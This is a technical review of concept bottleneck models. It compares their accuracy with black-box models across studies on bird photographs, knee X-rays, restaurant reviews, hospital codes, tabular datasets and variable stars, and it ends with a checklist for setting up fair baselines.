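The last three rows are identical once rounded to yes or no. The raw scores 4 and 6 are as far apart as 2 and 4, but their probabilities differ by less than 0.02. Raw scores therefore pass the most information to the label predictor, including differences unrelated to the concept, which is why soft values can mislead someone reading them.

In their bird models, Koh and colleagues passed raw concept scores to the second stage under both sequential and joint training. When they switched the joint model to probabilities, its error rose from 0.199 to 0.224. They suspect that the logistic function, which converts scores to probabilities, makes training harder. The function is nearly flat at high and low scores, so changing a score there barely changes the output, and training gets only a weak signal about which way to adjust.

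Hard values suit independent training because the labels are already yes or no. They are harder to use in joint training because a cut-off has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which blocks the error signal from f to g. Builders have to approximate the cut-off with a smoother function during training. The X-ray concepts avoid this problem because they are severity grades, such as how much the joint space has narrowed, and the model passes them on as numbers.

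### The 2020 results

The X-ray task was to predict the severity of knee arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients and ten concepts. The bird task was to name one of 200 species using 112 concepts. All models within a task started from the same pretrained image network. Lower is better for both measures, and the ± values are two standard deviations over training runs with different random seeds.

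| Model | X-rays, RMSE | Birds, share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 0.240 ± 0.012 |
| Sequential | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.243 ± 0.006 |
| Joint | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 0.199 ± 0.006 |
| Standard network | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 0.175 ± 0.008 |
| Standard network, no narrow layer | 0.443 ± 0.008 | 0.173 ± 0.003 |
| Standard network, concepts as an extra output | 0.425 ± 0.010 | 0.162 ± 0.002 |

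Koh and colleagues call the bottleneck models comparable to the standard network on both tasks, which is fair for the X-rays but not for the birds. The sequential and joint models did slightly better than the standard network on the X-rays. On the birds, the joint model's error was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's, well beyond the reported spread, and the sequential model made 39% more mistakes than the standard network.

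The last row is a useful control that many later comparisons leave out. That network is trained on the same concept labels as the bottleneck models, but its answer doesn't have to pass through the predicted concepts. Against this network, the joint bird model loses 3.7 points instead of 2.4, and the advantage on the X-rays shrinks from 0.023 to 0.007. Part of the bottleneck's apparent benefit therefore came from the additional labels.

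The X-rays were also an unusually favourable case. Radiologists use the same signs to assign the severity grade, so the concept list is close to complete by definition. The original study recorded most of the signs only for people who had reached a certain grade in at least one knee, and the researchers entered zero for everyone else. Those zeros partly reflect the grade, which may have helped the bottleneck models. Few psychiatric datasets have an answer so closely tied to a short list of visible signs, although a diagnosis made by counting symptoms comes close.

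Any drift under joint training barely showed in average concept accuracy. On the bird data, the joint model misjudged 3.1% of concept values, against 3.4% for the sequential one. Training for the concepts clearly helped, since linear classifiers trained to read them from inside the standard network misjudged 9.3%.

For the birds, f was a single linear layer. For the X-rays, it was a small three-layer network, which is harder to interpret, but replacing it with a linear layer gave similar accuracy.

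### Fewer cases and changed backgrounds

Koh and colleagues also retrained the models on smaller samples. On the X-rays, the sequential model needed only about 25% of the training data, or about 5,300 X-rays, to match the standard network trained on all 21,340. It still needed more labels, about 59,000 in total, because each X-ray requires ten concept labels as well as a grade. This can still be worthwhile when each new case means another procedure for a patient and a doctor is looking at the image anyway. The birds showed no comparable reduction in data. The joint model was slightly more accurate than the standard network on small samples, but the sequential and independent models were less accurate than both at every sample size.

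A further experiment tested what happens when a misleading clue stops working. The researchers cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In training, each species had its own type of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. In testing, they shuffled the pairings of species and background, so robins might appear on grass instead.

| Model | Share misclassified on changed backgrounds |
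|---|---|
| Independent | 0.482 ± 0.008 |
| Sequential | 0.496 ± 0.009 |
| Joint | 0.482 ± 0.018 |
| Standard network | 0.627 ± 0.013 |

A standard network can learn to associate a sky background with robins. A concept such as "red breast" applies to several species, which appeared on several backgrounds in training, so the background predicts the concept less reliably than it predicts the species. All the models still did far worse than on the original photographs, and the bottleneck models misclassified almost half the images.

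The researchers call this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary concept list to provide the same protection. The protection depends on the misleading clue being tied more closely to the answer than to the concepts. In a text dataset where all the depressed writers came from one forum, the forum's slang would predict the diagnosis better than it would predict the concept "mentions poor sleep", provided that people from other forums also mentioned poor sleep. If only the depressed writers mentioned it, the concept predictor could learn the slang too.

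### What theory says about the linear case

To explain why a bottleneck might help, Koh and colleagues analysed a case simple enough to solve on paper. The input has d numbers, each of the k concepts is a weighted sum of them plus noise with variance varC, and the answer is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance varY. One model predicts the answer directly from the input by linear regression. The other is an independent bottleneck made of two linear regressions. A model's excess error is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. With many training cases,

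excess error with the bottleneck / excess error without it ≤ ((k/d)·varY + varC) / (varY + varC)

The direct regression estimates d weights from answers that contain both concept noise and answer noise. The bottleneck also estimates d weights for each concept, but from labels that contain only concept noise. Answer noise affects only its second stage, which estimates just k weights, so varY appears with the factor k/d.

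Take k = 10 concepts, d = 1,000 input numbers and varY = 1.

| varC | Calculation | Upper limit on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.01 + 0.1) / 1.1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | (0.01 + 1) / 2 | about 0.51 |
| 10 | (0.01 + 10) / 11 | 0.91 |

With clean concept labels, the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. It has about half when the concept labels are as noisy as the answer, and almost no advantage when they are very noisy.

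The ratio can exaggerate the difference. With varC = 0.1, inputs of variance 1 and 12,000 training cases, the lowest possible mean squared error is 1.10. The direct regression reaches 1.20 and the bottleneck about 1.11. Both errors approach this minimum as the number of cases grows, so the models end up equally accurate and the formula describes only how quickly they learn.

The result depends on strong assumptions. All the relationships are linear, the inputs follow a normal distribution, and the concepts' weights satisfy a condition that keeps the concepts from duplicating one another. The two stages are also trained on separate datasets of n cases each, while the direct regression is trained on only one. The most important assumption is that the list of concepts is complete, meaning that the answer depends on the input only through them. Under that assumption, the ratio can never exceed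 1.

Suppose now that the list of ten concepts in the example is incomplete, and the answer also depends on something in the input that is unrelated to them and contributes a variance of 0.2. The bottleneck can never recover that part.

| Training cases | Excess error, direct regression | Excess error, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 6,000 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 12,000 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

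A concept bottleneck model is more accurate than a black-box model when there are few training cases, but less accurate when there are many. A comparison on a small dataset can therefore favour a concept list that would limit the model's accuracy on a larger one.

Hayashi and Sawada (2023) studied three-layer linear networks in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*. They found that a bottleneck drastically changes how the error on new data behaves, while adding the concepts as an extra output does not. Neither analysis covers the deep networks that most builders use for g.

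### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies report accuracy gaps of different sizes. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, trained basic models with hard and soft concepts, both independently and jointly. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, compared three models with hard concepts and three with soft ones against the same type of image network without a bottleneck. The black box in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* is a linear classifier on the same frozen image network. The table gives task accuracy in per cent, with the 2020 bird results for comparison.

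| Photographs of | Study | Black box | Hard concepts | Soft concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | Koh and colleagues | 82.5 | not tested | 75.7–80.1 |
| Birds (CUB) | Galliamov and colleagues | 91.9 | 64.4–65.0 | 63.9–70.8 |
| Birds (CUB) | Alshami and colleagues | 73 | 72–73 | 70–74 |
| Animals (AwA2) | Galliamov and colleagues | 89.3 | 83.6–85.3 | 85.2–87.6 |
| Objects (aPY) | Galliamov and colleagues | 86.6 | not reported | 79.2–79.7 |
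| Objects with labelled parts (PartImageNet) | Alshami and colleagues | 77 | 9–10 | 71–75 |
| Objects with labelled parts (Pascal-Part) | Alshami and colleagues | 89 | 52–70 | 80–83 |
| Everyday objects (ImageNet100) | *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* | 91.3 | not tested | 82.3 |
| Places (Places365) | *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* | 47.3 | not tested | 33.6 |

On the bird dataset, the best bottleneck model trails the black box by 2 points, trails it by 21, or leads it by 1, depending on the row. The gaps differ mostly because the black boxes range in accuracy from 73% to 92%, while the best bottleneck models range only from 71% to 80%. Choosing a weak black box can make the gap small, so "competitive with a black box" means little unless the reader knows how good that black box is for the dataset.

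The PartImageNet row shows how much accuracy can depend on what the first stage passes to the second. The dataset has only 40 concepts for 158 classes. Alshami and colleagues trained a classifier on the correct yes/no concept labels and it reached about 12% accuracy, so hard models at 9% or 10% were already close to what the labels allow. The soft models reached 71% to 75% with the same concepts. Concept accuracy was 98% or 99% for the soft models and 98% for the hard ones, so better concept recognition can't explain the difference. Nearly all of the additional accuracy must come from information in the soft values that the yes/no labels don't contain.

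More elaborate models narrow the gap with the black box on some datasets. Galliamov and colleagues added a penalty on how much information the concept values retain about the input. On the aPY objects, the penalty raised the soft joint model's accuracy from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%. One of the newer designs reached 87.9% with the penalty, compared with 86.6% for the black box. On the birds, the best model with the penalty was still 14 points below the black box.

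Accuracy also depends on the pretrained networks. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, training f partly to match the black box's outputs raised accuracy on ImageNet100 from 82.3% to 85.5%. Replacing the vision-language model that supplies the concept scores raised it to 90.1%. With a stronger image network, the bottleneck model reached 96.1%, compared with 96.6% for the black box.

High accuracy can also mean that the bottleneck isn't restricting anything. Many recent models compute the concept values as a weighted sum of a frozen network's outputs e(x), and then compute the answer as a weighted sum of the concept values. Two such steps in a row amount to one:

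f(g(x)) = W_f W_c e(x) = W e(x)

If there are enough concepts, W can be any matrix that an ordinary linear classifier could learn, whatever the concepts are called. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* shows this with a list of random letter strings and a list of Roman law terms, both of which gave more than 85% accuracy on ImageNet100. Once g included a nonlinear step and was trained to match the concept scores, an irrelevant list lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Training once with a nonsense list is an easy way to test whether any model of this kind depends on what its concepts mean.

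Scores from different papers are especially hard to compare. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* quotes the original paper's score of 74.3% for Label-free CBM on the birds, while Cagliyan and colleagues list 58.6% from a later comparison. They warn that the methods in such tables differ in their image networks, concept lists and what their classifiers can use.

### Choosing a scheme

Joint training is often recommended for accuracy, but its advantage varies. In Galliamov and colleagues' models with soft concepts, it was more accurate than independent training by 6.9 points on the birds, 2.4 on the animals and 0.5 on the aPY objects. With hard concepts, the advantage on the birds was 0.6 points, which suggests that much of the larger gain depended on the extra information soft values can carry. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* reports similar results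 for joint and independent training on photographs of industrial products, with joint training slightly ahead.

In *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) found no advantage for joint over sequential training in one comparison. Their model ranks the bird concepts so that each adds the most new information about the species, and it trains a separate label predictor for the first 8 concepts, the first 16 and so on. With all 112 concepts, accuracy was 73.2% with joint training and 73.8% with sequential training. The jointly trained model reached 71.8% with only 32 concepts, so a builder may lose less accuracy by shortening the concept list than by choosing the wrong training scheme. Ordinary sequential and independent models scored 69.9% and 70.4% in the same study.

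The choice between independent and sequential training may depend on which labels are available. Suppose that 10,000 texts have a diagnosis but only 340 also have concept labels. Independent training can fit f only to those 340. Sequential training fits g to the 340, uses it to predict the concepts for the other texts, and fits f to all 10,000. Independent training has the advantage if a clinic has thousands of records that list symptoms and diagnoses but contain no text, because f can learn from them directly while g learns from a separate collection of labelled texts.

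Independent training is best suited to models whose concept values people will correct, because f has learned from the same kind of values that a person would enter. Knab and colleagues note that a sequential model can respond to corrections in unexpected ways, since users don't know what values its concept predictor normally produces. They find no dominant training scheme among published models. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) favours sequential training as a compromise, because f learns from predicted values and the answer doesn't influence g.

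Sequential training is a sensible default when the model will mostly run without corrections, and independent training is better when experts will routinely check its concepts. Joint training is worth trying if the sequential model is much less accurate than the black box. The builder should run it with several values of λ and several random seeds, and keep it only if the accuracy gain exceeds the spread between seeds and remains when f receives yes/no values.

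## A worked comparison with a random forest and a neural network

Most of the accuracy gaps so far were measured on photographs. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, measured the gap on restaurant reviews and hospital records, using a concept model that a person can read from start to finish. Each concept is a list of words or codes, and a logistic regression computes the answer from the concepts. A random forest beat this model by 15.5 percentage points on the reviews and 6.4 on the records. The study leaves out some useful baselines, so it is less clear how much of the gap is due to the concepts.

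### Restaurant reviews and hospital codes

The reviews come from Yelp, a website where customers rate businesses. Lage and Doshi-Velez pooled all the reviews of each restaurant and counted the words. They kept 7,496 restaurants and 1,228 words that each appeared in the reviews of 10% to 25% of restaurants. The task was to predict whether a restaurant's average rating was good (at least four stars) or bad (at most two). Leaving out the restaurants in between makes the task easier for every model.

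The other dataset, Psych, contains hospital codes for the diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions of 9,802 patients with depression, rather than survey answers. It gives the number of times each of 989 codes appears in a patient's records in the two years before their first antidepressant prescription. The task was to predict whether the patient would be prescribed an atypical antipsychotic, such as quetiapine or aripiprazole, within a year of that prescription. This outcome depends on a doctor's decision as well as the patient's condition, so the results are weak evidence about predicting symptoms from a questionnaire.

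The researchers balanced the classes in both datasets, so random guessing scores 50%. They used 60% of the cases for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, which leaves about 1,500 restaurants and 1,960 patients in the test sets.

The concepts chosen for Yelp were mention of service, positive ambience and positive food texture, the same three used in the invented restaurant example. Those chosen for Psych were anxiety, female gender, addiction, and a visit to a hospital or emergency department. Age and recorded gender, which a real clinical model would keep, were deleted from the data, so the model had to infer gender from other codes, such as those for pregnancy care.

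Neither dataset came with concept labels, so Lage wrote a reference list for each concept. The list for food texture has nine words and the one for service has 23. The Psych lists, which draw on advice from psychiatric experts, range from 11 codes for anxiety to about 70 for female gender.

### Building a concept from accepted words

A concept is on if any word on its list occurs at least once:

c_j = 1 if Σ_i A_ij x_i ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

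Here x_i is the number of times word i occurs, and A_ij is 1 if word i is on the list for concept j and 0 otherwise. The concepts are hard, meaning each is either on or off, and the rule ignores how often a word occurs and what surrounds it. One "cozy" in 300 reviews has the same effect as 100 occurrences, and "not cozy at all" also turns on positive ambience.

Users only decide which words belong to which concept, and don't label any restaurants or patients. This is called feature-level feedback. Lage and Doshi-Velez cite a 2006 study which found that judging a feature takes a fraction of the time needed to label a case. The time saved should be especially large for hospital data, where labelling a case means reading a patient's chart.

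The user starts by naming one seed word for each concept. The program then extends the lists, one concept at a time:

1. For every word it has not yet proposed for the concept, it calculates the task accuracy the model would have with that word added. It leaves the label predictor unchanged at this point to save time.
2. It keeps the top 5% of the vocabulary by this measure, which is about 61 words on Yelp and 49 codes on Psych.
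3. From these, it proposes the word that the user is most likely to accept.
4. If the user accepts, the word joins the list and the program refits the logistic regression. If the user rejects it, the list stays the same.

After ten proposals, the program moves on to the next concept. The user gives 30 answers in total on Yelp and 40 on Psych. Each Yelp proposal took about two seconds to calculate.

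The program estimates the chance that the user will accept a word from their earlier answers. Someone who has accepted "waiter" will probably accept words that appear in reviews of the same restaurants. The program measures this overlap with Jaccard similarity, which in its simplest form is the number of restaurants whose reviews contain both words divided by the number whose reviews contain either. If "waiter" appears in reviews of 1,000 restaurants, "waitress" in reviews of 900, and both in reviews of 600, the similarity is 600/1,300, or 0.46.

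The following invented figures show why the program needs both scores. The user has started the service concept with the word "waiter", and the program keeps the three most predictive words.

| Candidate word | Task accuracy if added | Estimated chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| bland | 0.74 | 0.2 |
| manager | 0.73 | 0.7 |
| dirty | 0.72 | 0.3 |
| waitress | 0.69 | 0.9 |

The program proposes "manager". If it ranked words by accuracy alone, it would waste a question on "bland", which has nothing to do with service. If it ranked them by likely acceptance alone, it would propose "waitress", which adds less to the prediction.

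Lage and Doshi-Velez compared three ways of ranking proposed features on 10,000 artificial cases in which two concepts had similar effects on the answer, as anxiety and insomnia might. With four proposals per concept, task accuracy was 0.990 when the ranking combined predictiveness and likely acceptance, 0.966 with predictiveness alone, and 0.858 with likely acceptance alone. Ranking by predictiveness alone produced repeated proposals of features from the wrong concept, while ranking by likely acceptance alone missed features that belonged to the concept but rarely occurred together with the seed feature.

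### The accuracies

Two of the rival methods also use concepts. In active learning, the user labels whole cases, and a separate logistic regression learns to recognise each concept from those labels. The topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and the user ties each group to a concept by approving "anchor" words for it. The other three methods, which don't use concepts, are a sparse logistic regression (a penalty sets most of its weights to zero), a neural network with one hidden layer, and a random forest of 200 trees.

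The figures are test accuracies. For the concept methods, they are averages over 25 runs with different seed words.

| Model | Yelp, task | Yelp, concepts | Psych, task | Psych, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-level feedback | 0.780 | 0.707 | 0.606 | 0.778 |
| Active learning | 0.753 | 0.612 | 0.581 | 0.598 |
| Topic model | 0.811 | 0.596 | 0.611 | 0.648 |
| Sparse logistic regression | 0.696 | none | 0.588 | none |
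| Neural network | 0.909 | none | 0.635 | none |
| Random forest | 0.935 | none | 0.670 | none |

Feature-level feedback matched the intended concepts best, by 9.5 points on Yelp and 13 on Psych. It was about as accurate on the task as the other concept methods and clearly less accurate than the black-box models.

The raw differences make the loss look much smaller on Psych than on Yelp. But on Psych the forest itself is only 17 points better than guessing, against 43.5 points on Yelp. As a share of the forest's accuracy above chance, the concept model does about equally well on both:

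Yelp: (0.780 − 0.5) / (0.935 − 0.5) = 0.64

Psych: (0.606 − 0.5) / (0.670 − 0.5) = 0.62

The concept bottleneck model loses more than a third of the forest's advantage over guessing on each dataset. The neural network keeps 94% of that advantage on Yelp and 79% on Psych. Rudin's argument for expecting a smaller loss when the outcome is very hard to predict, as it is on Psych, doesn't apply to models restricted to a few concepts chosen in advance.

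### Complete definitions predicted worse

The simulated users accepted only words from the reference lists, so every concept error was an omission, meaning a "no" where the reference value was "yes". Omissions made up 29% of the concept values on Yelp and 22% on Psych. Some were inevitable, since a seed and ten proposals can't produce a list of more than 11 entries.

On Yelp, the omissions seem to have helped. Lage and Doshi-Velez also built lists by adding words at random from the reference lists, and these never came close to an accuracy of 0.780 at any length. A model with perfect concept values would apparently predict the ratings less accurately than one with 29% of the values wrong. They infer that some words belong to a concept but harm the prediction, and that their method avoids adding them.

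One likely reason is that a long list turns the concept on for nearly every restaurant. If each of the 23 service words occurred independently in 17% of restaurants, only 0.83^23, or 1.4%, of restaurants would have none of them. Real words cluster, so the true share with none is higher, but a concept that is nearly always "yes" is of little use.

Words on the same list can also support opposite predictions. "Reservation" suggests a more expensive restaurant and "manager" often suggests a complaint, yet both count as mentions of service. In the Yelp run with the highest concept accuracy, "mention of service" was defined only by the word "reservation". A user who saw only the concept's name would badly misread its weight. Anyone can find this mismatch by checking the one-word list, but it would be hidden if the concept predictor were a deep network.

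On Psych, random additions overtook the method only when some concepts had about 50 codes. By then, the lists for three of the four concepts were complete, and only the list for female gender was still growing. Better definitions would therefore probably not have closed much of the gap to the forest. Lage and Doshi-Velez similarly conclude that finding more predictive concepts would bring the largest improvement.

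### Weak points in the comparison

The concept model's narrow bottleneck allows only eight different predictions on Yelp and 16 on Psych, but its width doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. The neural network reached 0.909 on Yelp and 0.635 on Psych with a hidden layer that was just as narrow, with three units on Yelp and four on Psych.

The network's units differ from the concepts in two other ways. Each unit can pass on any value between 0 and 1, and it can give every word its own positive or negative weight. The study doesn't separate these effects, but rounding the hidden values to yes or no and refitting the last layer would. If accuracy on Yelp then fell to about 0.78, the concept model's loss of accuracy would come mostly from using yes-or-no values. If accuracy stayed near 0.91, the loss would come from the restrictions on what the concepts can mean.

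The topic model and active learning both passed soft values (probabilities) to the label predictor, and Lage and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that this gave both methods an advantage. The topic model's lead on Yelp also depended on how its topics for irrelevant words were set up. A version with a different setup scored only 0.71.

#### The missing linear model

The researchers chose the penalty on the sparse logistic regression so that the model would use about as many variables as there were concepts. On Yelp, that means about three words, while the concept model could use up to 33. The concept model's eight-point lead therefore doesn't show that concepts work better than raw words.

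A logistic regression with access to all 1,228 words would have been a much more useful baseline. It could well have come close to the neural network, which computes only three weighted sums of the same words. *XNNTab* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) reports a similar comparison for spam detection, based mostly on word frequencies. Logistic regression reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the classes) of 0.921, against 0.945 for a neural network and 0.947 for a random forest. If the same holds on Yelp, logistic regression would beat the concept model by around ten points. It would have far more weights to read, but each would belong to a single word.

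#### Simulated users

The simulated users accepted every word on Lage's lists and never made a mistake. Lage had also chosen reasonably predictive concepts and dropped seed words that often left a concept with too little weight. Real users would probably be worse at judging words and at choosing concepts and seed words. But the comparison is also unfair to feature-level feedback, because it gives active learning the same number of user responses even though labelling a whole case takes longer than judging a word.

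Real experts can also do more than accept or reject proposals. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent proposed yes/no questions about the emergency notes of children with head trauma. A linear model predicted traumatic brain injury from the answers to five questions. A team that included an emergency clinician reviewed the model after each round.

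The first model had an AUC of 0.92, but one of its questions was about a brain bleed, which doctors usually discover only from a scan. The team found that many of the children had arrived from another hospital already diagnosed. They removed these cases, along with any others that already had scan results. Later they noticed that the AUC was 0.93 at one hospital campus and 0.71 at the other, and gave the two campuses equal weight in training. The final model reached 0.91 overall and 0.80 at the lower-scoring campus. A widely used clinical rule scored 0.75, and a list of risk factors drawn up once and never revised scored 0.88. A random forest could have used the same notes that revealed the diagnosis, and the team would have seen only its high accuracy.

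#### What the plus-or-minus figures cover

Lage and Doshi-Velez report standard errors of 0.003 on Yelp and 0.002 on Psych for their method's average over 25 runs with different seed words. Someone building a model starts with only one set of seed words, and single runs vary √25 = 5 times as much as that average, by about 1.5 points on Yelp and 1 point on Psych.

The standard errors leave out the luck of which cases ended up in the test set. The logistic regression, which has no seed words, shows ±0.000 on both datasets, but nobody would expect exactly the same accuracy on 1,960 other patients. For an accuracy p measured on n cases, the sampling error is about

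√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.606 × 0.394 / 1,960) = 0.011

This is more than five times the published figure. The four readable models on Psych score between 0.581 and 0.611, so their order could easily change with another test set. The concept model's 62% share of the forest's advantage is also imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be from about half to three quarters.

The forest's 6.4-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. A more exact test would account for both models being tested on the same patients. Suppose the forest was right and the concept model wrong for 380 patients, and the reverse was true for 255. The difference is 125/1,960, or 6.4 points, and its standard error is roughly √(380 + 255)/1,960, or 1.3 points. Researchers can do this calculation only if they save each model's prediction for every patient.

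### Later concept models for tables

Lage and Doshi-Velez relied on someone to name the concepts beforehand. The method in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2022) instead generates many sets of concepts that predict the answer well, then shows an expert a few that differ from one another. The researchers tested it on vital signs from hospital patients, using an invented rule that a patient needs urgent attention if at least two of five signs cross a threshold. Without any concept labels, the method recovered four of the five thresholds and missed the one for blood pressure. Because the researchers wrote the rule, the five concepts fully determined the outcome, which is unlikely with a real outcome.

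*TabCBM* (Zarlenga, Shams and colleagues, 2023) proposed the first general definition of a concept for tabular data. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) summarises such a concept as a nonlinear function of a group of correlated columns. A concept for metabolic risk, for instance, might combine weight, blood sugar and blood pressure. TabCBM can learn such concepts with labels for only some of them or with none, and Zarlenga and colleagues report that it matches or outperforms leading methods on artificial and real tables. Its concepts are more flexible than a list of codes but harder to check.

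#### Rules added after training

XNNTab, a method from Elhadri and colleagues, also starts without named concepts. It trains an ordinary neural network, uses a sparse autoencoder to split the last hidden layer into separate features, and then searches for a simple rule that describes when each feature is strongly active. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the features. The table gives macro F1 on seven public datasets. XGBoost is a popular program for gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another so that each reduces the errors left by the earlier ones.

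| Dataset | Logistic regression | XNNTab | Neural network | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.782 | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.799 | 0.815 |
| Customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.747 | 0.750 |
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.657 | 0.716 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.947 | 0.957 |
| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.838 | 0.942 |
| Gestures | 0.224 | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.596 | 0.638 |
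| Cars | 0.358 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.908 | 0.974 |

XNNTab beats the random forest on six of the seven datasets but loses to XGBoost on six of seven, so how good it looks depends largely on which tree model it is compared with. Logistic regression is within a few points of XGBoost on three datasets and does very poorly on some of the others. A builder can only tell which kind of dataset they have by running logistic regression on it.

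The model is not fully interpretable, although Elhadri and colleagues describe it that way. The rules are added after training and don't restrict what the features respond to, which helps explain why accuracy stays close to the neural network's. The rule for one spam feature requires few uses of "edu", some exclamation marks and a long run of capital letters, but it describes only 42% of the 2,340 emails that strongly activate the feature. On the forest data, a single prediction also uses an average of 115 active features. Elhadri and colleagues note that the search doesn't find a rule for every feature.

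#### When every model gets the same concepts

*Concept bottleneck models for interpretable variable star classification with Gaia DR3* (Yin, 2026) sorts 18,000 stars whose brightness varies into six types. It uses a table of 12 named quantities, such as period and colour, that were already suitable as concepts.

| Model | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | 99.8 |
| Random forest | 99.8 |
| Concept model with four numbers per concept | 99.1 |
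| Neural network | 95.8 |
| Concept model with one number per concept | 94.4 |
| Logistic regression | 91.7 |

Most of the 5.4-point gap between the one-number concept model and the tree models reflects the difference between neural networks and trees, since the ordinary neural network also trails the forest by 4 points. The one-number concept model is in effect a smaller neural network. Yin attributes the gap to the bottleneck, which is hard to accept because all the models received the same 12 quantities.

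A random forest could serve as the label predictor of a concept model. It would depend only on the 12 quantities, and an astronomer could correct one of them and recompute the answer. Nobody could follow how the forest gets from the concepts to the answer, but that is also difficult with Yin's main model, whose label predictor has two hidden layers. Logistic regression is the best of the models with directly readable weights, at 91.7%, so using a readable label predictor here lowers accuracy by about 8 points.

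Some of the accuracy may come from the way Yin prepared the data. The catalogue lacks three of the quantities for half the stars, all of which belong to three of the six types. Yin filled the gaps with constants, which partly reveal a star's type. Replacing the constants with random values lowered the concept model's accuracy by 1.1 points. A decision tree can isolate a constant with two cuts, so the forest may have benefited more than the concept model did.

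The size of the gap also depends on the mix of cases. Yin's main results use equal numbers of each type. Weighting the types by how common they are in the catalogue reduced the difference in F1 to 1.6 points, because the concept model did well on the two most common types. The balanced Psych results could change similarly in a clinic, where the share of patients who go on to an antipsychotic is unlikely to be half.

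Named concepts didn't help the model transfer to another dataset in this study. On stars from another survey, the forest's accuracy fell to 43.8% and the concept model's to 17.5%, about the level of guessing. After further training on stars from that survey, the forest recovered to 96.3% and the concept model only to 53.3%. However, comparing the two surveys one concept at a time showed which quantities had changed most, including one that the two surveys defined differently.

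### Setting up a fair baseline

For a table of moderate size, the black-box baseline should normally include boosted trees. *Beyond Churn* (2026) cites broad comparisons in which tree ensembles often lead on medium-sized tables with irregular distributions. Tuning makes a large difference to boosted trees. *xRFM* (2025) gives XGBoost an Elo rating of 1,373 with tuning and 1,188 with default settings on the TabArena-Lite benchmark. On the usual Elo scale, the tuned version would beat the default version in about 74% of direct comparisons. Ratings in *TabAbax* (2026) still put tuned boosted trees in the same range as several neural networks designed for tables.

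A plain neural network can be a very poor baseline. In *TabLoRA* (2026), one reached an AUC of 0.63 on the income data, against 0.93 for XGBoost. After searching for a suitable architecture, Elhadri and colleagues found a gap of just 2 points in macro F1 on the same task. TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial tables, had the highest AUC on 11 of the datasets in *TabLoRA*, including those for diabetes and credit risk. It is therefore worth adding when the dataset is small.

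No single baseline can show where a concept model loses accuracy. Each of the following comparisons isolates a different part of the loss.

| Compare the concept model with | What the difference mainly measures |
|---|---|
| The same label predictor, given the reference concept values | Mistakes by the concept predictor |
| Boosted trees, given the same predicted concept values | The cost of a simple label predictor |
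| A neural network with an equally narrow layer and no named concepts | The cost of giving the values a fixed meaning |
| Logistic regression on all the input variables | Whether the concepts improve on a simpler readable model |
| The best tuned black box on all the input variables | The total cost in accuracy |

The checklist below covers the rest of the design.

- Use the same cases, input variables and test set for every model, and spend as much effort tuning the baselines as the concept model.
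- Let logistic regression use every variable, with a tuned penalty. If a short version is also of interest, allow it as many raw variables as the concept lists contain.
- Run the narrow neural network with soft values and again with yes/no values if the concepts are hard.
- Give the score for always choosing the commonest answer, and the share of the best black box's advantage over that score that the concept model keeps.
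- Test on the mix of cases expected in use, or reweight the results to match it.
- Report the variation between training runs and starting concepts separately from the sampling error of the test set, and save the individual predictions so that models can be compared case by case.
- Look for filled-in constants, notes written after the diagnosis and other giveaways before training any of the models.
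- Collect at least some feedback from real users. If that is impossible, simulate users who make mistakes and start from mediocre seed words.

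## Text classifiers with concepts written and scored by language models

Lage and Doshi-Velez defined each concept by a list of words, so "not cozy at all" still counted as a pleasant ambience. A language model can score a concept from the whole sentence. It can also write the list of concepts, so a builder can make a concept bottleneck model for text without experts or hand-labelled cases. On some datasets, these models beat a random forest by a wide margin. They score between 0 and about 12 points lower than a neural network trained on the same texts. Some of the smallest gaps come from models whose concept values have little to do with the concepts' names.

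### Finding the concepts

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, introduced Text Bottleneck Models (TBM). A language model, GPT-4, writes the concepts and scores the texts, and the label predictor is a single linear layer. Typical concepts for restaurant reviews are "service" and "food quality", each with a few possible categories as its value. The list grows in a loop, which K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *ClinStructor*, summarise as follows:

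1. The language model scores every text on the current concepts.
2. The linear layer learns to predict the answer from the scores.
3. The program picks out the texts with the highest loss.
4. The language model reads those texts and proposes further concepts, and the loop starts again.

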